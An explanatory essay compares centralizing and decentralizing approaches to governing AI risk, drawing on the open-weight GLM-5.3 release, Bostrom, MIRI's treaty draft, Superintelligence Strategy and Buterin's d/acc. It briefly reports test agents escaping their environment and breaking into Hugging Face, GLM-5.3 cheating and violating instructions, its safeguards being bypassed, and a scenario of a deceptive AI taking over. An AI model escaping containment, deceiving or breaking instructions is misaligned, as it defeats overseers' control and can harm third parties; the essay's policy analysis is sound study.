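# Centralizing or Decentralizing AI Risk Governance: The Beliefs That Divide the Two Sides

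## What centralizing and decentralizing AI governance mean

AI risk governance is the set of laws, company policies and technical controls meant to keep advanced AI from doing large-scale harm. People who think such harm is a serious possibility have long disagreed about how many actors should have control over advanced AI. A centralizing approach reduces the number of actors who may build, hold or authorize the most capable AI, or gives one authority the power to stop the others. A decentralizing approach keeps AI capability, or authority over it, spread among many actors who can check one another. The two sides disagree about which approach makes disaster less likely and about which disaster they most want to avoid.

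### Three ways to release a dangerous model

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a coding model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can read code, identify a flaw and confirm that it is real. That was slightly above the 83.8% Z.ai reported for Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. GLM-5.3 was worse at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen, who reported the figures for Reuters, noted that nobody had independently verified them.

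Such a model can help a hospital's engineers find and repair a flaw, or help a criminal find the same flaw and break in. Developers have so far chosen among three policies.

Anthropic lets only vetted organizations use Mythos 5. According to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the company limited an earlier Mythos model in the same way to give trusted defenders a head start, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable.

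A developer can also sell a model widely but make it refuse risky requests, and reserve a less restricted version for customers it has vetted. Shao (2026) explains in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that these refusals block some legitimate security work along with attacks. In November 2026, OpenAI responded by offering a specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of approved customers.

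Z.ai announced a delay of about two weeks for safety testing, then let anyone download GLM-5.3. It argued that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain free software also need strong defensive tools, and should not depend on a few companies for access. For example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had used Z.ai's previous model to investigate a break-in after American models declined to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai conceded that it could not control what people did with GLM-5.3 after its release.

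Fasano and colleagues later reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for a competitor, so their results call for some caution, though they also acknowledged that the model can help defenders. It is hard to say how much harm will follow. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a joint American and British government test in which another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, did not achieve the most severe kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20.

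### What "open weights" means

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training that determine how it responds to any input. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion of them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the usual distinction between open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private and let people use the models only through interfaces the developers control.

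In practice, closed and open models differ in what the developer can do after release. Each request to a closed model goes to the company's servers, so the company can screen or refuse it, ban the user's account, or withdraw the model. Users run copies of an open model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do with it. They can also train the model further, and a modest amount of training can remove the refusals the developer built in. A developer may publish a model's weights but keep the training data secret, so a model with open weights is not necessarily fully open.

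Governments also lose much of their control over open-weight models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control, but only at the right chokepoints. Open models have trailed the best closed ones, lately by a matter of months, so keeping one model closed only delays wider access to similar capabilities.

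### Four things that can be centralized

The dispute over GLM-5.3 is about who holds the weights. People also use "centralized" to describe who builds frontier systems (the most capable models at a given time), who makes the rules, or who can enforce a stop. A plan can centralize one of these without centralizing the others.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organization Forethought, examines who should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Some proposals would merge all Western efforts to build AGI into one project. The paper argues that a merger would end the race among Western companies, and with it some of the pressure to skimp on safety, but would also remove the rivals who have both the skill and the motive to expose a developer's malpractice. It tentatively concludes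 against merging and warns that nobody should be confident either way.

Those who hold a model's weights may not be those who built it. One company trained GLM-5.3, and anyone with enough hardware can now have a copy. Theft can also put weights in other hands without the builder's consent, which is why people debating AI governance also discuss data center security.

The rules may come from a company's own safety policy, a national legislature, an international body or several of these at once. A rule-maker may lack the power to enforce its rules. For example, a standards office can publish careful tests but have no power to halt a company that fails them.

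The reverse also happened in the United States in June 2026, when the government was able to stop new models before it had settled the rules for doing so. Days after unveiling two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic took them offline to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the administration's framework for vetting new models was voluntary and unfinished at the time.

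Mixed arrangements are common in other industries. For example, many airlines compete, but one regulator can ground them all. The AI equivalent would be many companies building systems under a single licensing body.

| Arrangement | Who builds | Who holds the weights | Who makes the rules | Who can enforce a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many companies under one licensing body | Many companies | Each company, for its own models | The licensing body | The licensing body |
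| One national project whose models many firms adapt and sell | One project | The project | The government behind it | The project or the government |
| Several companies that publish open weights, with no licensing | Several companies | Anyone | Each company | Nobody, after release |

Leading companies have moved toward the arrangement in the first row. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in November 2026 that new legislation could let a federal testing center decide when developers must pause, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for an industry in which many companies can succeed, but under shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. It doesn't say who would enforce those limits, which a decentralizer would want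 to know before agreeing to them. Forethought doubts that the arrangement in the second row would last, because a single project that chooses to let others sell its models can change that policy, whereas a company with rivals must sell to survive.

### The three dangers

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In a small example from July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The larger fear is that people could be unable to correct or switch off a far more capable system.

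Misuse by many is serious harm that individuals or small groups do with AI when a large number of people have access to it. This can happen even when the system works perfectly, because the harm comes from the person giving it instructions. Software attacks are currently the most discussed case, and biological weapons are the most feared.

Abuse by a few means that those who control the strongest AI systems use them to take or keep power over others. A government might use AI to replace soldiers and officials who would refuse an unlawful order. A developer might build in what Forethought calls a secret loyalty, so that a widely sold model serves one person or group at a critical moment. The concern is based more on who would have the means to do this than on any incident so far.

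*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates autonomous misalignment from harmful human use because their causes differ and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other. For example, a model that faithfully obeys its owner solves the alignment problem in a narrow sense, but a would-be dictator would want that too. The paper also defines permanent human disempowerment, which could have more than one cause, as a state in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term future and has no realistic way to get it back.

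People who favor centralizing tend to stress misuse by many, since each additional person with a dangerous model might use it badly. They also stress misalignment, because they think companies in a race will not stop to fix a system that is behaving oddly. People who favor decentralizing stress abuse by a few. Many of them also take misuse seriously, but would address it with better defenses rather than by having a central authority restrict who has access. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin takes this approach in d/acc, his program for speeding up defensive technologies that do not give a central authority more power.

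Misalignment fits this division least well. Forethought concluded that one Western project might raise or lower the risk of an AI takeover, depending largely on whether it provoked China to go faster. A single model can also fall into more than one category. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on outside tests in which the model carried out multi-stage attacks and, in separate trials, violated its instructions.

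### What a crux is

A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. Most arguments about AI contain many disagreements but only a few cruxes, and a disagreement can be a crux for one party but not the other.

Suppose two people disagree about whether GLM-5.3 helps attackers more than defenders. One runs security for a chain of hospitals. She thinks attackers gain more, so she wants such models restricted, but she would accept open release if someone showed her that hospitals could repair flaws faster than criminals exploited them. The other is a civil-liberties lawyer who thinks defenders gain more. He supports open release because he does not trust any government to choose who may use powerful software, and he would still support it if he were persuaded that attackers gain more. The question is a crux only for her, so evidence about repair times might change her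 position on open release but would not change his.

### Two texts from April 2025

Two publications from the same month have become shorthand for opposite expectations about AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is a scenario in which a fictional American company automates its own research, races a Chinese rival to superintelligence, and finds signs that its best system is deceiving it. In one ending, the small committee in charge continues anyway, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the committee slows down, brings computing power and outside experts into one project, and builds a system that obeys, which leaves a handful of people controlling the world's most powerful technology.

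*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world profoundly but gradually, as electricity and the internet did, only as fast as people and institutions can absorb it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect ordinary means of control to keep working, and would rather make society resilient than keep AI in a few hands.

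The gap is narrower in the short run than the titles suggest. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, authors from both teams agreed that AI that could do virtually everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. The *AI 2027* authors who took part called their 2027 date plausible but earlier than their median forecasts.

### Who controls frontier AI in late 2026

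A small group of companies builds the top AI models. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and prominent Chinese ones include Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The US government influences who can join them mainly by controlling access to hardware. In November 2026, the Trump administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes this as the latest attempt to limit Chinese training of top models.

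Control of the weights is split, because the strongest models are closed while Chinese companies publish open ones. American businesses adopt the open models because they are cheap and good enough. Officials have considered making companies disclose their use of these models but have not restricted the Chinese developers, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. American industry also has a stake in open models. In a July letter, Nvidia, Palantir and Meta urged policymakers not to undermine competition and drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*).

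American developers still write most of their own safety rules. The federal testing center that Amodei would empower is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent leader. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that it has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the center's staff had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office, which worries people who want its findings kept free of politics.

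The Trump administration and AI companies can hold back a model, but they do so through improvised measures. In June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved, and said that this should not become the long-term default. By July the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to two unnamed people in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though a White House official denied that it approves releases. Companies have also held back models themselves. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and on November 30 Anthropic announced a six-week delay for its latest model. All of these measures apply to companies that still hold their own weights, and they cannot recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

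## The case for centralizing

Nobody can take back GLM-5.3, and in general nobody can uninvent a technology. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses that fact to argue for much stronger central control. The paper is about technology broadly and says little about AI, but people who want to centralize control over AI reason similarly.

### The urn of inventions

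Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

His main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have the bomb. In his version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Governments might close physics departments and classify the discovery, but someone would leak it or rediscover it. Very few people would want to destroy a city, but with billions able to do it, hundreds probably would, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity.

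The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world order, which has three features:

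- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- States have no reliable way to solve problems together when their vital security interests conflict.
- People and governments have varied motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

A black ball could also be a technology that only powerful actors can use. For example, a new weapon might give the government that strikes first such an advantage that none dares to wait. Bostrom notes that a race to superintelligence could have this structure. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone willing to take bigger risks.

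He considers four remedies. Stopping invention everywhere is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, although he favors slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Changing people's motives would help surprisingly little. He suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how many such people a disaster would require. Going from 1,000 to 500, for example, helps only if a disaster would require more than 500 people but no more than 1,000.

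The remaining remedies are preventive policing, to stop individuals, and global governance, to stop states. To show how intrusive the policing might be, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device that sends video and sound to computers that look for suspicious activity. He calculates that this system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. He argues that governments may have to build such systems before they know of a specific threat, because building them takes years and a dangerous discovery could spread online within days.

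Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also declines to say whether these remedies would be worth their dangers. His argument gives people reason to want stronger policing and global governance only to the extent that the hypothesis is probable.

### The argument applied to AI

People who would centralize control over AI claim more than Bostrom does. They believe that advanced AI is the kind of technology he describes, and that central control would be worth its price. Their case runs as follows:

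1. If development continues, AI will become able to devastate civilization, either on someone's instructions or in pursuit of its own aims.
2. If many actors can build or hold such AI, at least one will misuse it or take a reckless risk with it.
3. Better defenses and voluntary restraint will not reliably prevent the resulting disaster.
4. Nobody could undo the disaster, so controls must be in place before the capability spreads.
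5. Some authority, or a few authorities working together, could find and stop those who would go ahead anyway.
6. That authority would be less dangerous than the disasters it prevented.

So either fewer actors should be able to build, hold or authorize the most capable AI, or someone should have the power to stop the others.

The conclusion leaves open who should have that power and what they should do with it. Three proposals give very different answers.

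### An international halt

The most restrictive of the three comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about misaligned AI for many years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing AI systems, and developers could still build safe, specialized ones, such as software for self-driving cars.

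The treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Some existing models took more than the ban would allow. DeepSeek, for example, used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train R1. Developers could still train older models further, but only with up to 10^23 operations.

The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that now requires 10^24 operations would require only 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring training runs that small. A limit on computation would therefore stop working unless the research stopped too.

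To check compliance, the coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips. Governments would combine sales records, intelligence, power-use data, inspections and whistleblower tips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A cluster at that limit would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, even running nonstop at its rated speed. Inspectors would initially need physical access to the monitored chips. Governments would also interview AI researchers, of whom perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to do the banned work.

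An executive council would run the coalition. At first, only the United States and China would sit on it, each with a veto. If a country or company broke the rules, members could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupt its project.

Scher and colleagues list the beliefs that separate their plan from less costly ones:

- Alignment is probably a hard problem that could take decades, and it would be irresponsible to count on AI systems to solve it for us.
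- Nobody can predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so the halt has to come early.
- Inspectors must find existing chips as well as track new ones, because even a small share of the world's chips could be enough to train a dangerous system.
- Defensive technology will not be enough, because AI will probably make possible at least one catastrophic weapon that is too hard to defend against.
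- World leaders would agree to a halt if they understood the risk, since even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

This plan depends on all six premises, including a very strong version of the fifth. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their main model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. An AI treaty would have to do better, because its supporters think a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. They concede that the political will doesn't exist yet, and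 that the plan would be less effective if developers found ways to make powerful AI with far fewer chips.

### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes much less centralization. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want several responsible states to have advanced AI and to keep the most dangerous systems from terrorists and small hostile regimes.

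They treat superpowers and terrorists differently because threats can deter a superpower but may not deter a terrorist. For superpowers, they rely on what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that seeks a monopoly on superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden interference in training and, in extreme cases, extend to attacks on data centers. They think this situation largely exists already, because data centers are hard to hide and even harder to defend.

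The proposal relies on nonproliferation to counter terrorists, and this has three parts. Governments would track AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, using licenses, inspections and chips that can report roughly where they are. Companies would protect model weights well enough to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, though not the best foreign intelligence agencies. Developers would screen requests and check the identity of customers who want access to risky capabilities. An international rule would also forbid releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

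The nonproliferation part depends heavily on the third premise, that defenses will not be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues say that technologies favoring defenders should spread widely, and that only potentially catastrophic ones favoring attackers should be restricted. They put engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids and water systems in the second group. They see nonproliferation as a temporary measure that gives society time to become more resilient. People can support it without believing that AI will develop aims of its own. But rivals would have to cooperate, since restrictions on American developers would not have stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3.

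Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt, arguing that militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and that governments will break a treaty they cannot verify or enforce. MIRI's draft, which came out several months later, has detailed plans for verification and enforcement but does less to address militaries' desire for those capabilities.

### A single national project

Some people would rather have a single government they trust build superintelligence first, because they assume that somebody will build it and that rivals will not keep a promise to stop. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for an American AI project modeled on the Manhattan Project.

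Advocates also expect the national project to make development safer. Forethought's 2024 paper on merging Western projects acknowledged that pooling their computing power could give the United States a longer lead over China, which could let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. Having one project instead of several would also mean fewer targets for thieves and fewer chances of building a misaligned system. But China might respond by speeding up its own development and trying harder to steal the results.

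Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives another reason to prefer a government to a company. If AI could rapidly improve itself, the first project to build AGI might become so much more powerful than everyone else that it amounted to a world government. If the project belonged to a company, its chief executive or largest shareholders could then rule everyone under corporate rules not designed for political power. The note adds that the government would probably intervene anyway, so planning the arrangement would be better than improvising it.

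The same reasoning counts against leaving the project to one nation. Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies, so that if one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. These are weakly held conclusions about one scenario, and Forethought doesn't claim that an international project would be best overall.

Supporters of a national project have to accept the second premise, because they don't want many actors racing to build dangerous systems. They also have to accept a version of the sixth, that one government can be trusted with an extraordinary advantage. They don't have to believe that any authority could stop AI development worldwide, and many favor a national project because they think nobody could.

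People who support MIRI's treaty therefore have good reason to oppose a national project. If nobody knows how to align superintelligence, an American one would be as deadly as a Chinese one, and the project would spend years breaking the limits the treaty is supposed to set. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose it because, they argue, satellites would easily spot such a project and China would sabotage it rather than accept permanent American dominance. All three groups want to centralize something, but carrying out one group's plan could block another's.

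### The worry about concentrated power

Supporters of these plans generally accept that central control could lead to tyranny. Bostrom warns that if the wrong group captured a world government, political progress might end permanently. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of a surveillance system, and argues that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a more oppressive one from being built in a panic. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on rival states to prevent any one of them from dominating. Scher and colleagues at MIRI say that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, which would be far worse than having inspectors in data centers. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is coming soon and would obey its owners. It is much weaker if AI will advance slowly or remain under the control of many groups,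 because then forgoing central control would not give a tiny group unlimited power.

### The beliefs the case rests on

The three plans share the belief that ordinary competition among AI developers is too dangerous. They differ on most of the others.

| Belief | International halt | Nonproliferation | National project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to devastate civilization or give its owner overwhelming power | Needed | Needed | Needed |
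| Developers will not learn to align superintelligence in time | Needed | Not needed for keeping AI from terrorists | Must be false, or the project itself causes the disaster |
| Defenders will not be able to keep up with attackers | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| The most dangerous AI will keep requiring many specialized chips | Needed | Needed for chip tracking | Not needed |
| The United States and China will accept limits and let each other check them | Needed | Needed only for limits aimed at terrorists | Not needed |
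| Those in control will be less dangerous than what they prevent | Needed of a joint council | Needed of several states | Needed of one government |

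## The case for decentralizing

An international halt, a nonproliferation regime and a national project would each give somebody extraordinary power over AI. People who favor decentralizing think this is the weakest point in the case for central control. Many of them also fear an AI disaster. Their argument, at its strongest, runs as follows:

1. Whoever controls the most capable AI could rule everyone else, because AI can do the work of the soldiers, officials and informers on whom rulers have always depended.
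2. Nobody should trust any person, company or government with that much power, since good intentions at the start do not guarantee good conduct later.
3. Central authorities make mistakes and create dangers of their own, and everyone under them suffers the consequences.
4. Restrictions on access to AI will not hold for long, because the methods are widely known and the costs keep falling.
5. Society can keep the harm from misuse tolerable by strengthening its defenses, and defenders need good AI to do it.
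6. People can correct mistakes while power is spread out, but they may never be able to remove an authority that has AI to protect it.

So many actors should have capable AI, or a say over it, and governments should put more effort into defense than into deciding who gets access.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin introduced d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), published days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and failed to keep him out. Buterin thought OpenAI had good intentions in giving its board the power to fire the chief executive, as a check on a company that might take dangerous risks. But in practice, he wrote, a handful of unaccountable people acted on secret information and would not explain themselves until employees threatened to quit. He thought "far too many plans to save the world" likewise give a small group extreme power and leave everyone else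 hoping the group uses it well.

The "acc" in d/acc stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. Buterin would speed up defensive ones, including air filters, cheap virus tests, secure operating systems for phones, and vaccine recipes that any modern hospital could follow.

He believes free societies do best where defense is easy. Switzerland leaves much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he thinks it has survived partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. He says the same of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia where people long lived outside the control of any state. He thinks the opposite happened on the open Eurasian steppe, which had no such barriers.

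Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) argues that when defense is hard, people fight until the strongest person takes power, or someone offers protection and then stays in charge permanently. Governments have less reason to coerce anyone when defense is easy. For example, if computers were secure, police would have less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers.

A few mountain societies are weak evidence for a general rule, and mountains stop armies better than they stop viruses or hackers. The point about coercion is stronger because it doesn't depend on geography. Governments often justify surveillance by citing a threat, and better defenses weaken that justification.

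Buterin worries that AI will remove old limits on central power. He quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", which reflects how no emperor could watch every village. In 2023, OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and he fears that a political elite of 500 could use similar tools to control a whole country.

In an essay on the balance of power between governments, companies and crowds, Buterin (2026) also argues that control over technology spreads less than it once did, because companies can now sell products that customers can use but cannot inspect or alter. He wants governments to spread that control more widely, for example by banning contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, or by taxing technology that companies refuse to share.

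### When the center is the danger

Buterin's main objection to central control is that "the center is often itself the source of risk", and his examples come from Covid. Several governments funded research that made viruses more dangerous, which he says may have caused the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne. Compulsory distancing and vaccination provoked a political backlash that he thinks could last for decades.

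These examples vary in strength. Nobody has established that research caused the pandemic. The delay over airborne spread is better evidence, because health agencies around the world look to the same organization for advice and can all repeat its error. The backlash is a real drawback of compulsion, but voluntary measures might have led to more deaths. The examples give people reason to be wary of central authorities, but they don't establish that independent actors would have done better.

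Buterin also rejects effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants all technology to advance as fast as possible. He argues that spreading AI without strengthening defenses might prevent a dictatorship by one group, but would leave everyone vulnerable to catastrophe and to whoever promised to protect them from it. It would also not stop AI systems from overpowering humanity. He opposes slowing all technology too, because people would lose enormous benefits and whoever cheated would get ahead.

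In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) is sympathetic to Buterin but finds gaps in his argument. Buterin says the pursuit of profit will not produce the right technologies, but he doesn't specify how to change the market so that it does. In 2025, Buterin proposed ways to fund public goods without a central planner. Nielsen also notes that people have been quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even profitable ones such as asbestos and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Buterin credits the ozone layer's recovery to international agreements, so he evidently accepts some shared rules and objects mainly to authorities that nobody else can check.

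### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend some of the same policies but are less worried about AI itself. *AI as Normal Technology* contrasts nonproliferation with resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes.

Supporters of decentralizing first argue that it is hard to make a model that nobody can misuse. Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a persuasive email. Nothing in the request shows whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, and the other steps in the scheme may look just as innocent. Email filters, browser warnings and trained staff can stop the attack no matter who or what wrote the message. The equivalent defenses against biological weapons include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

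Advocates of decentralizing call nonproliferation brittle because a single failure can defeat it. If someone steals a model's weights or learns to train a similar model cheaply, a society that relied on restricting access has little else to protect it. Restrictions also leave fewer companies in the market, so a flaw in one popular model could expose every product built on it, much as worms once spread among computers running Microsoft Windows. If only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees can study them closely enough to do some kinds of safety research.

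In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear nonproliferation was enforceable because bombs require enriched uranium, whereas AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They think restrictions can delay wide access by a few months at most. To delay it longer, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones, which would give officials growing power over what people may build and publish. They compare this to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. The government eventually gave up most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

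Supporters of central control would dispute the comparison with uranium. MIRI's treaty and Hendrycks and colleagues' plan both assume that specialized AI chips can be the physical bottleneck. Even a short head start can be valuable, as it was for the defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short delay can help defenders, but they think governments should use the time to build resilience. Their proposals fall into four groups:

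- Protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labor markets.
- Fund research on AI risks, require openness from developers of high-stakes systems, and bring more technical experts into government.
- Build early-warning systems, protect whistleblowers, and help hospitals, schools and power companies find their own security flaws.
- Encourage competition, open models and a variety of regulators, so that no single body is in charge of everything.

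Only the last group is clearly decentralizing, and a supporter of MIRI's treaty could accept most of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that competition and open models might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't require AI progress to stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that harm occurs when people put AI to use, which leaves many opportunities to intervene even if the models improve quickly. But they acknowledged in 2026 that attackers can use a new capability without waiting for large organizations to adopt it. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

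The case for decentralizing also depends on governments doing work they have so far neglected. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and software companies all to act, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. Kapoor and Narayanan use this difference to explain the neglect, but it is also a reason to doubt their plan. If the work doesn't get done, dangerous capabilities will spread to a society that is not ready for them.

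### What one project would take from everyone else

Some people object to a single dominant AI project even if it would be safe. These pluralists question what gives anyone the right to decide for everyone else.

If conscientious people ran a project powerful enough to overrule every government, everyone else would live at their mercy, even if they used it to cure diseases and end poverty. Pluralists compare this to having a kind master. The slave may live comfortably but isn't free, because the master could stop being kind at any time. The comparison comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as the absence of domination. Persuading people or selling them things they want is a legitimate way to gain influence because they can refuse, but nobody could refuse a project that was able to take over the world.

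Pluralists also doubt that the people in charge of a centralized project would stay conscientious. People behave well partly because they need the cooperation and good opinion of others, and someone with overwhelming power needs neither. Such a project would also attract people who want power for its own sake. Pluralists point out that nobody can guarantee that a very powerful person would serve humanity, just as engineers cannot yet guarantee it of a very powerful AI.

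Several projects would help because each would face rivals, though a small number might collude. An international project would be more legitimate than a national one, but only if citizens consented to it, and there may be no time to ask them if AI advances quickly. Pluralists can still accept that competing developers may find it harder to agree on safety standards, and even that a single project might be the least bad option. But they would want that project's leaders to recognize what they were taking from everyone else.

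### Different reasons for the same conclusion

Some people favor decentralizing because they doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to this view. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They take misuse more seriously but think ordinary policy can handle it. They say their support for open models would be harder to defend if an uncontrollable superintelligence were coming.

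Other people agree that AI could cause a catastrophe but fear centralized control more. They don't necessarily want everyone to have dangerous AI. In 2023, Buterin ran polls on three platforms asking whether people would rather give someone a monopoly on a technology too dangerous for general use or delay it by ten years. Respondents overwhelmingly chose delay, whichever monopolist he named. His followers are not a representative sample, but their answer makes sense. Someone who mainly fears a monopoly might prefer a halt that applies to everyone over a national project, as long as the people enforcing the halt did not become monopolists themselves.

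A third position is that spreading power is the safer course. Buterin mostly holds this view. He takes the risk of human extinction seriously, and cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers on average gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of causing it. But he expects a well-defended world with many centers of power to cope better than one that relies on a single authority. This position is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that spreading power protects people from misaligned AI as well as from tyrants.

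People can also support resilience because they think AI is unusually dangerous. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their policies may be right for the opposite reason, since slowing defenders would be reckless while adversaries are improving their attacks. But it also calls for the United States and its allies to keep control over AI's direction, so it only partly supports decentralizing.

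### The objection from short timelines

Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that there would be time to build all the defenses he wants if powerful AI were fifty years away, but that AGI might be only three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. Governments must therefore, in their view, slow down dangerous technologies as well as speed up protective ones.

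In reply, Buterin supports making people legally liable for harm their AI causes. If that isn't enough, he supports being able to cut the world's available computing power for a year or two. He calls both measures "temporary stopgaps" because he expects that in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now. The cut would apply equally to everyone, unlike some American proposals, in which one country would race ahead and then dictate terms to the rest.

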